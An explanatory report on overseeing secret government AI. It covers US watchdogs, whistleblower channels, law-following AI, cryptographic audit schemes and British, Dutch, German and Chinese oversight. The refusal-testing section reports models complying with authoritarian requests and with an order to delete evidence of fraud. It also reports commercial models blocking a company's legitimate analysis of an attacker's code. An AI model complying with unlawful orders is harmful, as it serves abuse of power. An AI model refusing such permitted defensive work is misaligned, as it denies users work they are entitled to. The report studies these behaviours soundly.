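A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. That is one answer from one service, but it suggests that staff may have the least help with classified work, which is also the hardest for outsiders to see. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models, which supports the argument that the state should have models it can inspect.

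GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it should meet, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but both were still open in late October. GAO cannot force an agency to act. It suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which were still open in May.

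The programme is short of staff, and Hegseth has also changed its purpose. In his January 2026 strategy, he defined Responsible AI as using models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. The AI office, which is responsible for safeguards, has reported since August 2025 to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who later tried to remove Anthropic's safeguards.

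The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has shrunk too. Hegseth cut it by more than half in 2025, and it had 45 positions that September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Testers can find faults that a policy office would miss, such as a targeting system that fails in bad weather, but only if there are enough of them to run the tests.

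GAO has less access to the intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, the agencies must generally cooperate with GAO but may withhold information about covert action and about intelligence sources and methods. The details of a secret surveillance model could easily fall under those exceptions.

### Inspectors general after the dismissals

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can usually read classified files. In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general published a redacted evaluation of governance and purchasing at the department's AI office (DoD Inspector General (2024)). Such a review can show whether an office manages its contracts properly without showing what analysts ask the models to do.

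The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general, but this gives inspectors general little protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving either. Eight of them sued. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

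The Pentagon's inspector general's office still investigated its own boss, Pete Hegseth. In December 2025, under an acting head, it found that he had put American personnel at risk by sending details of strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But that inquiry began after a magazine published an account of the messages and senators asked for an investigation. Somebody inside a classified AI programme would probably have to raise the alarm before a similar inquiry could begin.

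The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. Congress must receive an explanation. This requirement is a safeguard because blocking an investigation would alert the congressional committees.

### The privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can also read classified material, and its 2014 review helped discredit the bulk collection of phone records. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new investigations or issue official reports, though its staff can continue some existing work.

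Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued and won in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling within weeks and later sided with the president. The board does not appear to have regained a quorum since the dismissals.

Even a full board could examine only part of secret AI, because Congress limited its work to counterterrorism. Software for finding foreign spies or monitoring military staff would mostly fall outside its remit. The board can recommend, but not order, that an agency end a programme.

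### What a whistleblower may do

Staff and contractors who discover a serious abuse in an intelligence agency can lawfully report it to Congress, even if it is classified. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the procedure:

1. The whistleblower takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
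3. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the whistleblower may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions for doing so securely.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law, and disagreements about policy do not count. This is a problem when the complaint is about AI, because an agency's lawyers may have approved some of the most worrying uses.

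The head of an agency can also delay the process. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

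A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, took much longer to reach congressional leaders, about nine months according to news reports in early 2026. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless, and the public cannot judge the allegation, but a programme could do a great deal of harm during a delay that long.

Agencies are not allowed to punish staff for using these channels, for instance by revoking their security clearances. But intelligence employees generally cannot take a retaliation case to court and have to rely on inspectors general. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 may therefore also have made whistleblowing riskier. In September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers that he was overhauling the Pentagon's complaints process and that there would be "no more anonymous complaints".

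None of these channels allows anyone to give classified information to a reporter. Anyone who does so risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. In July 2026, Hegseth announced a task force to find and prosecute "leakers", according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

### Reporters and the Super Intelligence Office

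Reporters have nonetheless disclosed much of what the public knows about classified AI, including the spy agencies' $9 billion request for chips and the terms of several Pentagon contracts. More of this information has come from leaks and lawsuits than from press briefings.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told reporters they could lose their building passes for seeking information officials had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. Almost every major news organisation refused to sign the new rules, and their reporters handed in their passes that October. The *New York Times* sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled that important parts of the policy were unconstitutional. The Pentagon then closed the press offices inside the building and required reporters to have escorts. Reporters can still phone sources, but they are less likely to meet an official willing to explain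 why a new system worries the staff.

The Pentagon's AI office also tells the public less about its officials than it used to. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and job titles, and the Pentagon renamed its office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean that the office has superhuman AI. Vincent found in November that the office's redesigned website names only the head and the principal deputy, whereas earlier versions listed other officials.

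Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven targeting programme. These names had been public, so it is hard to see what national security purpose removing them serves. Congress can still demand them, but an outside researcher or a soldier with a complaint about Maven has a harder time finding out who is responsible.

### AI that helps decide what is secret

The Pentagon has also begun to use AI to manage secrecy. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If it works, the system will eventually become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which designated officials have traditionally made. The system might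 be a searchable record of officials' decisions, or it might effectively make the decisions for them.

There is a good case for trying automation. The Air Force says that hundreds of officials classify information with outdated software, make frequent errors and often classify too much. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute per page, seven hours a day and 250 days a year, one reader would need more than 1,300 years to get through them, so without automation few people will ever see most of them. Faster declassification would help historians, reporters and members of Congress whose aides lack clearances.

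Mistakes would also spread faster. If the system wrongly released one page in a hundred, it would make 1.4 million errors on the backlog alone. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that adversaries could combine harmless-looking documents to work out a secret.

For oversight, overclassification is the more serious mistake. A model trained on officials' past decisions could learn to overclassify as they have, and do so with each new document. The current classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but a model might copy past decisions made for those reasons without detecting the motive. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. An independent body could check the system by having people review a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to keep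 documents secret.

### Who might expose the location-tracking programme

These outside checks would add little to what Congress could learn about the hypothetical agency whose thirty analysts search Americans' location data for contacts of foreign spies. The agency would not have to list the programme in a public inventory. GAO might never hear of it, and the privacy board would probably lack authority to review it because the search concerns espionage, not terrorism. An inspector general could examine the model's instructions and results, but would first need a reason to investigate.

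The analysts would be the most likely source of that reason. An analyst could complain to the inspector general, but if the agency's lawyers had approved the purchase, the complaint might be rejected as a policy disagreement. The analyst could then go to the intelligence committees through the procedure described above, or break the law by calling a reporter.

An order to search for people who organise protests against the president would give an analyst a much stronger complaint, based on the Privacy Act. The inspector general could ask for the model's logs as evidence. But an analyst can complain only after learning of the order. An official with direct access to the model could enter it alone, and the logs would help only if someone else checked them.

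## Experiments on models that refuse unlawful orders and on checking secret systems

An official who can give orders directly to a secret model doesn't need an analyst, who might object. Two technical measures could partly replace that check. Developers could train the model to refuse unlawful orders, or an agency could use cryptography to prove that it followed certain rules without revealing its work. Researchers have tested both ideas, but there are no public results from classified systems.

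### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the first idea, that models should refuse unlawful orders. It argues that AI agents able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The alternative is what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its boss whenever it expects the boss to get away with it.

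Under older proposals, programmers would have translated particular statutes into code. Current models can read laws and court rulings in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues would instead train agents to obey the law in general. The law would place duties on the agents without giving them any rights. Obeying core criminal and constitutional law would matter most. Agents would not have to follow every rule perfectly, and might sometimes take a legal risk when the law is unclear.

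The case for AI models that refuse unlawful orders is strongest in government, because human officials risk prosecution and lawsuits and AI agents do not. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who secretly stops a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only a "person" and the state may be immune.

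They would therefore require agents to pass a test of law-following before the government could use them in sensitive roles. Congress could also require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. They admit that such rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, which they consider perhaps the most significant objection. Many details are unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and does not claim a consensus.

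### Whether current models refuse

Few tests of this have been published. The most relevant is *The Dictatorship Eval* by the political scientist Andrew Hall, who thought nobody had systematically measured how models respond to authoritarian requests. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a system of mass surveillance or spreading disinformation. Some of the scenarios concerned abuses by companies. Other AI models scored the answers out of five, and a score of four or more counted as resistance. Hall had not yet compared these scores with human judgements.

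Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five models complied almost every time when the request looked like routine technical work and only the surrounding material showed its purpose. This is a serious weakness because much of the work on a real surveillance system would be routine maintenance.

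Hall's project later tested more models on a different set of 103 scenarios. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, copied these overall scores from its public leaderboard on 20 July:

| Model | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

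The scores show that a government looking for a compliant model would have several to choose from. They can't be used to tell whether models improved after March, because the scenarios had changed.

Tests of other unlawful orders show a similar spread. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. In ten runs per model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused, Grok-4 refused five times, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never refused. The scenario is set in a company, but an agent that deletes records on request would also be a problem for an inspector general who relies on a model's logs.

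Published tests of whether models refuse unlawful military orders seem to be rare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes one by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders, and calls it one of the only published papers to test language models against the laws of war.

The results on propaganda are more mixed. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers, using material from more than 2,100 real influence operations that authoritarian states had aimed at other countries. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claim more harmful.

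Many requests are hard to judge even for a person. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) deliberately includes requests that could be ordinary technical tasks, such as building a facial recognition system that works across several cameras. A city could use that system to find a lost child or to follow a dissident, and the request might look the same in both cases.

Models that refuse too much can also block legitimate work. Live in the Future describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked leading commercial models to analyse an attacker's code after an attack on its systems in July 2026. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. A government's cyber defenders could easily have the same problem. The blog also complains that Claude Fable 5 "refuses 91% of requests", but this is weaker evidence because the figure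 covers only scenarios designed to be harmful, not ordinary work.

Hall warns that his results do not show what someone with special access inside a government or lab could get a model to do. An agency could retrain its own copy, or a supplier might deliver a version with looser limits, as Anthropic did. The experiments show that labs can train models to refuse blatant requests, but are weak evidence of how a model on a classified network would behave.

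### Who decides what the model refuses

A model can also refuse in ways that protect a government. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

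The pattern extends beyond requests about China. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, reports that models refused on average 34 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticising repressive governments and 14 percent of those criticising freer ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction trained into a model's weights is present in every copy of the model. A government that trained its own model could build in such restrictions on purpose, and its officials might describe them as safety features.

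A law-following model would avoid some of this by using public law as its standard, but it would still need a way to settle unclear cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own legal reasoning, which could lead it to act on very unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the model predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. Predicting rulings works badly for rules that bind the executive but are unlikely to reach a court, such as many rules on secret surveillance.

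Earlier surveillance programmes show how much a model's refusals would depend on which legal authority it followed. If a model in 2001 had accepted the Justice Department's legal opinions as final, it would have helped with the warrantless wiretapping. A later model asked to help collect phone records in bulk would have cooperated if it had predicted the FISA court's view, but refused if it had correctly predicted the federal appeals court's 2015 ruling. Officials could also withhold the legal reasoning from a model, as they withheld it from the NSA's own lawyers after 2001.

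The president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether Congress could still require agencies to use models that might reject the president's interpretation. If it can't, a law-following model would offer little protection against a president with cooperative lawyers.

Refusal also raises a democratic objection. Hall describes the worry that private companies could "dictate to our democratically elected government" which requests are acceptable, and Emil Michael said much the same about Anthropic's contract. A trained refusal would give a company more practical power than that contract gave Anthropic, because the contract terms could not stop Claude from answering.

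O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law is a more legitimate standard than a company's own values because elected legislatures make it. This is a good answer for clear cases such as murder or ballot fraud. In unclear cases, the company's training would still influence how the model read the law. Congress could limit this influence by setting the tests itself, but judges might then gain too much power, since one district judge's ruling could change how every government agent behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges could hear such disputes first.

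Even a well-trained model does less than a conscientious official, who can both refuse an unlawful order and report it. If the model only refuses, the person who gave the order can try a different model without anyone else finding out.

### How a secret process can prove that it kept the rules

Cryptography could make it harder to hide such an attempt. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Google alone received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders so that suspects do not find out, then forget to unseal them.

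The system uses a public ledger to which the participants can add entries but from which nobody can delete any. It works as follows:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a "commitment" to it, which is like a sealed envelope, along with the date on which the secrecy ends.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its demand to the company. It posts a commitment to the demand and a proof that the demand matches a judge's order.
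3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's entry before it supplies the data. It then posts its own commitment and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. From time to time, the courts jointly calculate statistics about all their orders.
5. When the secrecy ends, the judge releases the order, and anyone can check that it is the one the judge originally committed to.

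To make a commitment, the judge's computer adds a random string *r* to the order *m* and calculates *c* = SHA-256(*m*, *r*). SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. The judge publishes only *c*, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from *c* to the order. The random string prevents people from testing guesses, such as a list of likely email addresses. The judge also cannot swap in a different order later, because it would have a different fingerprint.

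The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are "zero-knowledge", meaning they show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For example, an agency can prove that its demand and the judge's order contain the same email address without revealing the address. If linking the demand to a single order would reveal too much, the agency can prove only that the demand matches one of a large group of orders.

For the statistics, each judge splits a secret number into random-looking shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeals courts. The example below uses three judges and three appeals courts, and keeps only the last two digits of every sum.

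| | Secret number of orders | Share for court A | Share for court B | Share for court C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 52 | 19 | 36 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 64 | 81 | 57 |
| Judge 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 58 |
| Total, last two digits | 20 | 24 | 45 | 51 |

Judge 1's shares add up to 107, which becomes 7. Court A sees only 52, 64 and 8, and can learn nothing about any judge from them. When the three courts combine their totals, they get 120, which becomes 20, the correct answer. The individual numbers stay secret as long as at least one appeals court protects its shares.

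### Measured performance and assumptions

Frankle and colleagues tested the calculations on one computer with 16 processor cores, using made-up figures. Once the twelve simulated appeals courts had their shares, they added up the numbers from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. The United States has about 900 federal judges. Without the appeals courts, the same kind of sum took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data, could take tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

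The proofs were also practical. Each was only 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. Checking one took at most about a third of a second, even when the agency hid its order among 1,000 others. But the tests covered simple statements, mainly that two sealed documents had the same content. Proving compliance with a complicated statute would be much harder.

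The system depends on judges recording their orders honestly. It can handle dishonest agencies and companies, but relies on each to report the other. If an agency posts one demand and sends a different one, the company can tell the judge. If the two collude and post nothing, the cryptography cannot detect it. Frankle and colleagues would then rely on a trial judge to ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. This is a weak safeguard for intelligence work, which seldom leads to a trial.

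They nevertheless suggest using the system for the FISA court, which has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, also applied cryptography to surveillance under secret law. Such a system might have revealed sooner that the NSA was checking phone records against numbers that did not meet the court's standard. If the agency had needed to prove that each number matched a recorded approval, most of the proofs would have failed. The NSA said the improper checks were a mistake, and this method is better at catching mistakes than deliberate concealment.

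### Checking how an agency uses a model

The same steps could apply to the hypothetical agency that searches Americans' location data for contacts of foreign spies. An outside body would approve the exact instructions for the model and post a commitment to them. For each search, the agency would post a proof that it had used those instructions. If an official told the model to look for protest organisers instead, the agency could not produce a valid proof. At the speeds measured in 2018, producing the proofs would be manageable for thirty analysts but far too slow for a system that read every message in the country.

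The biggest difference is that no company would be involved in the searches. The agency would already have the data, and might also own the computer and the model. The broker that sold the data would not see the searches, so nobody would notice if one were missing from the ledger. Someone outside the agency would have to control the computer's logs, or at least be able to inspect them.

The rules would also have to be precise, because a computer can easily prove that two sets of instructions are identical, but not that a search had a proper purpose. Fixed instructions would work much better for a repetitive search than for an analyst's open-ended conversation with a model.

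Overseers might also want to know which model the agency was using. A testing body could publish the fingerprint of a model that had passed a law-following test, and an inspector could later compare it with the model on the agency's machine. Any retraining would change the fingerprint. Proving remotely that a particular answer came from that model takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover billions of arithmetic operations. Still, a 2024 system called zkLLM could prove a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Such a proof would confirm which model produced an answer, but it would not show that the question was lawful or reveal a second copy of the model running on a machine the overseers did not know about.

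## How other countries oversee secret state technology

Britain, the Netherlands and Germany each have an outside body that must approve many secret operations before they begin. Its members have security clearances and can read the agency's reasons, so they can learn about an operation without a leak or a lawsuit. The American FISA court works similarly but covers less, and excludes most hacking abroad and the purchase of data. China has no such body, although its government has far more control over AI companies than the three European governments do.

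### Britain's double lock

British agencies need a warrant to tap a phone, hack a computer or collect communications in bulk. A minister decides whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. The government calls this the "double lock" in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). In an emergency an agency can start with the minister's approval alone, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days.

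The judges approve nearly every request. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) comes from IPCO, the office of the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, who leads the judges and a team of inspectors. Its figures add up to about 7,200 requests that a judge could have refused. The judges refused 13: eight to hack devices, three to keep legally privileged material, one to intercept communications and one to hold a class of datasets. They asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of these after the agency explained or revised its request, so the number of refusals understates the judges' influence.

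Judges have less control over bulk collection. In 2024 they approved all 80 bulk warrants for interception, hacking and communications records. Each warrant lists the purposes for which staff may examine the data, but in the vast majority of cases the agencies rely on the full range of purposes. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific. A judge who approves a bulk warrant knows roughly what the agency will collect but very little about what it will try to learn from the data, which is mostly what AI changes.

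IPCO's inspectors check what happens afterwards. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, and they can compel officials to hand over documents. In July 2024, the day before a general election, the foreign secretary refused to show the inspectors papers cited in requests for certain operations abroad. No public authority had refused them a document before. Leveson sent the next foreign secretary a formal demand and received the papers by September.

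A finding against an agency does not always change what it does. Under British rules, agencies were not supposed to invite phone and internet companies to volunteer customers' communications data under exemptions in data protection law. IPCO found that MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had made arrangements with companies without regard to this rule. Leveson accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, and a new code of practice dropped the rule in June 2025.

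Oversight also depends on agencies telling the truth. MI5 gave two courts false evidence about an informer known as Agent X, claiming it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. A BBC reporter disproved the claim with a recording. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct.

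IPCO has only recently begun to look closely at AI. In March 2025, it announced that it wanted to understand how AI might let agencies investigate more people and intrude further on their privacy (IPCO, 2025). Inspectors now ask about tools that analyse intercepted data or help staff apply for warrants, including AI features in ordinary software. IPCO's technology advisers have also written an *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions for judging a model at each stage, from the first idea to the use of its results. But the framework is not the legal test for a warrant, and the advisers cannot bind the judges.

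Agencies also want to train models on large collections of personal data. A 2024 law created a lighter approval process for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. In its draft code, the government suggested that using data to build or test a machine-learning model could be relevant to whether a dataset qualified. IPCO agreed, but warned that some models might be a reason for more protection.

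IPCO received £15.3 million for 2025–26, about 4 percent less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. In *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, the campaign group Privacy International argues that some of the powers IPCO oversees should not exist in a democracy and that the rest lack adequate safeguards.

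### The Netherlands: binding review, then a looser law

In the Netherlands, the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD) need a minister's permission to hack a target or intercept communications. A three-member committee, the TIB, then rules on whether that permission is lawful. Two members have long experience in the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, whether a milder method would work, and whether the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible. If they find the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, and the TIB reviews each renewal.

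In 2025 the TIB reviewed 4,615 requests and found 206 of them unlawful. Some had careless errors, such as missing information. The services corrected nearly 70 percent of the 206 and resubmitted them successfully. For the other 60, the services either dropped the request or had it rejected again. Some of those 60 would have targeted people who were not suspected of being a threat, in the hope of learning about someone else.

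| | Britain, 2024 | Netherlands, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | About 7,200 | 4,615 |
| Refused at first | 13 (0.2%) | 206 (4.5%) |
| Still refused or dropped after revision | Not published | 60 (1.3%) |

The Dutch refusal rate was about 25 times the British one. The comparison is rough because British judges settle some problems by asking questions before they rule, and the two countries count different kinds of requests. Still, the Dutch TIB refused far more often without halting secret work, and it decided about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's permission.

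The services nonetheless found the 2017 intelligence law a hindrance, as TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament. A Temporary Act loosened it from July 2024 for certain work, mainly investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. It made several changes:

- Before hacking a computer, a service can explore it for weaknesses with permission from the service's own head and no review by the TIB.
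- When sampling internet cables to find useful traffic, a service no longer has to justify each channel.
- The TIB no longer reviews automated analysis of one type of bulk data, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing for the Dutch parliament.
- Ministers can appeal against the TIB's rulings to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

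A separate oversight body, the CTIVD, can now make binding decisions during and after an operation, in place of some of these advance reviews. A good argument for this is that hackers often cannot predict what they will find inside a network. But the service may already have people's data before anyone outside it objects. According to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025*, its binding oversight of the exploration stage began only in October 2025, 15 months after the act took effect, though its ordinary supervision of hacking continued.

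Dropping the review of automated analysis matters most for AI, because at that stage a model could search the records of huge numbers of people nobody suspects of anything.

The services used the Temporary Act for only 70 requests in 2025, so its effects are still unclear. The TIB found three of the 70 unlawful. The defence minister appealed against one ruling and won, because the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the operation and how the service would reduce the data. The TIB complains that it has to write much longer decisions because they can be appealed, which is a burden for an organisation with 17 staff.

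The CTIVD has direct access to the services' computer systems and can require their staff to answer questions, under oath if necessary. These powers let it investigate suspected political misuse. At the request of a parliamentary inquiry, it examined whether the services had targeted critics of the government's coronavirus policy, and reported in February 2026 that they had never investigated anyone for criticism alone.

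In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis in both services, to map their uses and estimate the risks to citizens. The CTIVD has also examined how the services filter bulk intercepts. They use broad filters to find threats they do not yet know about, so they store more data. The law permits this, but the CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* questions whether legislators foresaw the method and its consequences. The same question could easily arise if a law permits "automated analysis" and the services use a model developed after parliament passed the law.

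The government plans to merge the TIB and the CTIVD's oversight work into one body under a new law, expected in summer 2028.

### Germany's court and control council

Germany strengthened its oversight because a court ordered it to. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the law under which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted communications between foreigners abroad. The government argued that the constitution's protection of private communications did not cover foreigners abroad. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it did, and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law.

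The court required one independent, court-like body to decide on important surveillance measures and another independent body to inspect the BND's work on its own initiative. It also held that the BND could not use the "third-party rule", a common excuse for secrecy, to keep material from its overseers. Under that rule, an agency may not pass on a foreign partner's information without the partner's consent.

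Germany's parliament created the Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022, to oversee the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. Parliament's intelligence oversight panel elects the six members of the council's judicial branch for twelve years, mainly from Germany's highest courts. When the BND's leadership orders bulk interception, the council must confirm that the order is lawful before interception starts. The council also reviews the BND's hacking abroad and surveillance that could expose journalists' confidential contacts. Its administrative branch inspects other parts of the BND's work, such as its search terms.

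The new limits are less strict than they sound. The law lets the BND intercept up to 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, far more than it could realistically process. The council also does not oversee the armed forces, which do their own signals intelligence. The council reports in secret to the parliamentary panel at least every six months, and there seem to be no public yearly totals of approvals and refusals to compare with the British and Dutch figures.

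The council does not appear to have published detailed views on AI, but the court has addressed it. In its 2020 judgment, the court said the law might have to regulate the BND's algorithms so that independent overseers could follow how they work. In a 2023 case about police data-analysis software in Hesse and Hamburg, it warned that self-learning systems could drift away from what people had programmed and become increasingly hard to check. The problem would be at least as serious in a secret service.

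### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act barely applies to intelligence agencies. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. If the police borrowed such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the act would apply to that use. The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a lab that sells a model in Europe apparently keeps its usual duties, such as documenting the model, even if a spy agency is among the customers. Those duties probably wouldn't apply to a version that the lab built only for the agency.

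The agencies must still obey national constitutions, intelligence laws and the European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception needs independent authorisation at the outset and safeguards at every later stage. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law also applies when a government makes telecommunications companies keep or hand over customers' data for national security. But these rules concern privacy and data, and do not require an agency to test a model's accuracy before using it, a step the AI Act would require for many civilian systems that could seriously harm people.

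European overseers would also have trouble learning how a model was made. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They think smaller states can realistically control where a model runs and which data it uses, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A Dutch inspector could examine how the AIVD uses an American model, but would need the lab's cooperation to find out whether its developers had given it a hidden loyalty.

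### China: control over companies without an outside check

The Chinese state has the power over private AI companies that some supporters of state-held compute want for elected governments. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities, who had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The state also owns small stakes with special rights in units of large technology companies. Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, criticised regulators in 2020, and days later they stopped the company from selling shares.

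China's government also directs computing power. State-owned telecommunications companies run many of the largest data centres, and the government steers new ones towards eight regional hubs under a national plan. According to news reports in 2025, officials told technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips and ordered state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips from unfinished projects. An American president would need a specific legal power to give such orders, and the companies could sue.

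No independent body controls how the Chinese state uses AI. The intelligence law allows secret technical surveillance after "strict approval procedures", but does not require approval from a judge or any other outsider. The Communist Party leads the courts and the legislature. Party inspectors punish officials, sometimes severely, but they answer to the same leadership. The registration rules for chatbots cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to agencies' internal systems.

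Outsiders know little about China's secret compute. The government reported total national computing capacity of about 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). These totals include commercial data centres, with no separate figure for military or intelligence use. China has stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the main international ranking, and foreign experts have learned about some of them from research papers. A 2025 Reuters investigation reported that military purchasing notices mention models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the notices do not show how many the armed forces use or what for.

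China shows that a state can restrain private AI companies without becoming more accountable to its citizens. The Communist Party controlled the courts and the press long before modern AI existed, so China's example is not evidence that state-held compute leads to authoritarian rule.

### Warrants and general-purpose models

In the earlier example, thirty analysts search purchased location records for contacts of foreign spies. If they worked for one of Britain's three intelligence agencies, the agency would need a warrant under the double lock to keep and examine the records, even though it had bought them. Dutch and German advance review probably wouldn't cover the purchase, because that review applies to particular methods such as interception and hacking. The CTIVD could still find the records by looking in a Dutch service's systems.

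If an official then told the model to look for protest organisers, even the British system probably wouldn't stop the search, because the judge would have approved the dataset and a list of purposes, not each instruction. An inspector might find the instruction in the model's logs, but perhaps only months later.

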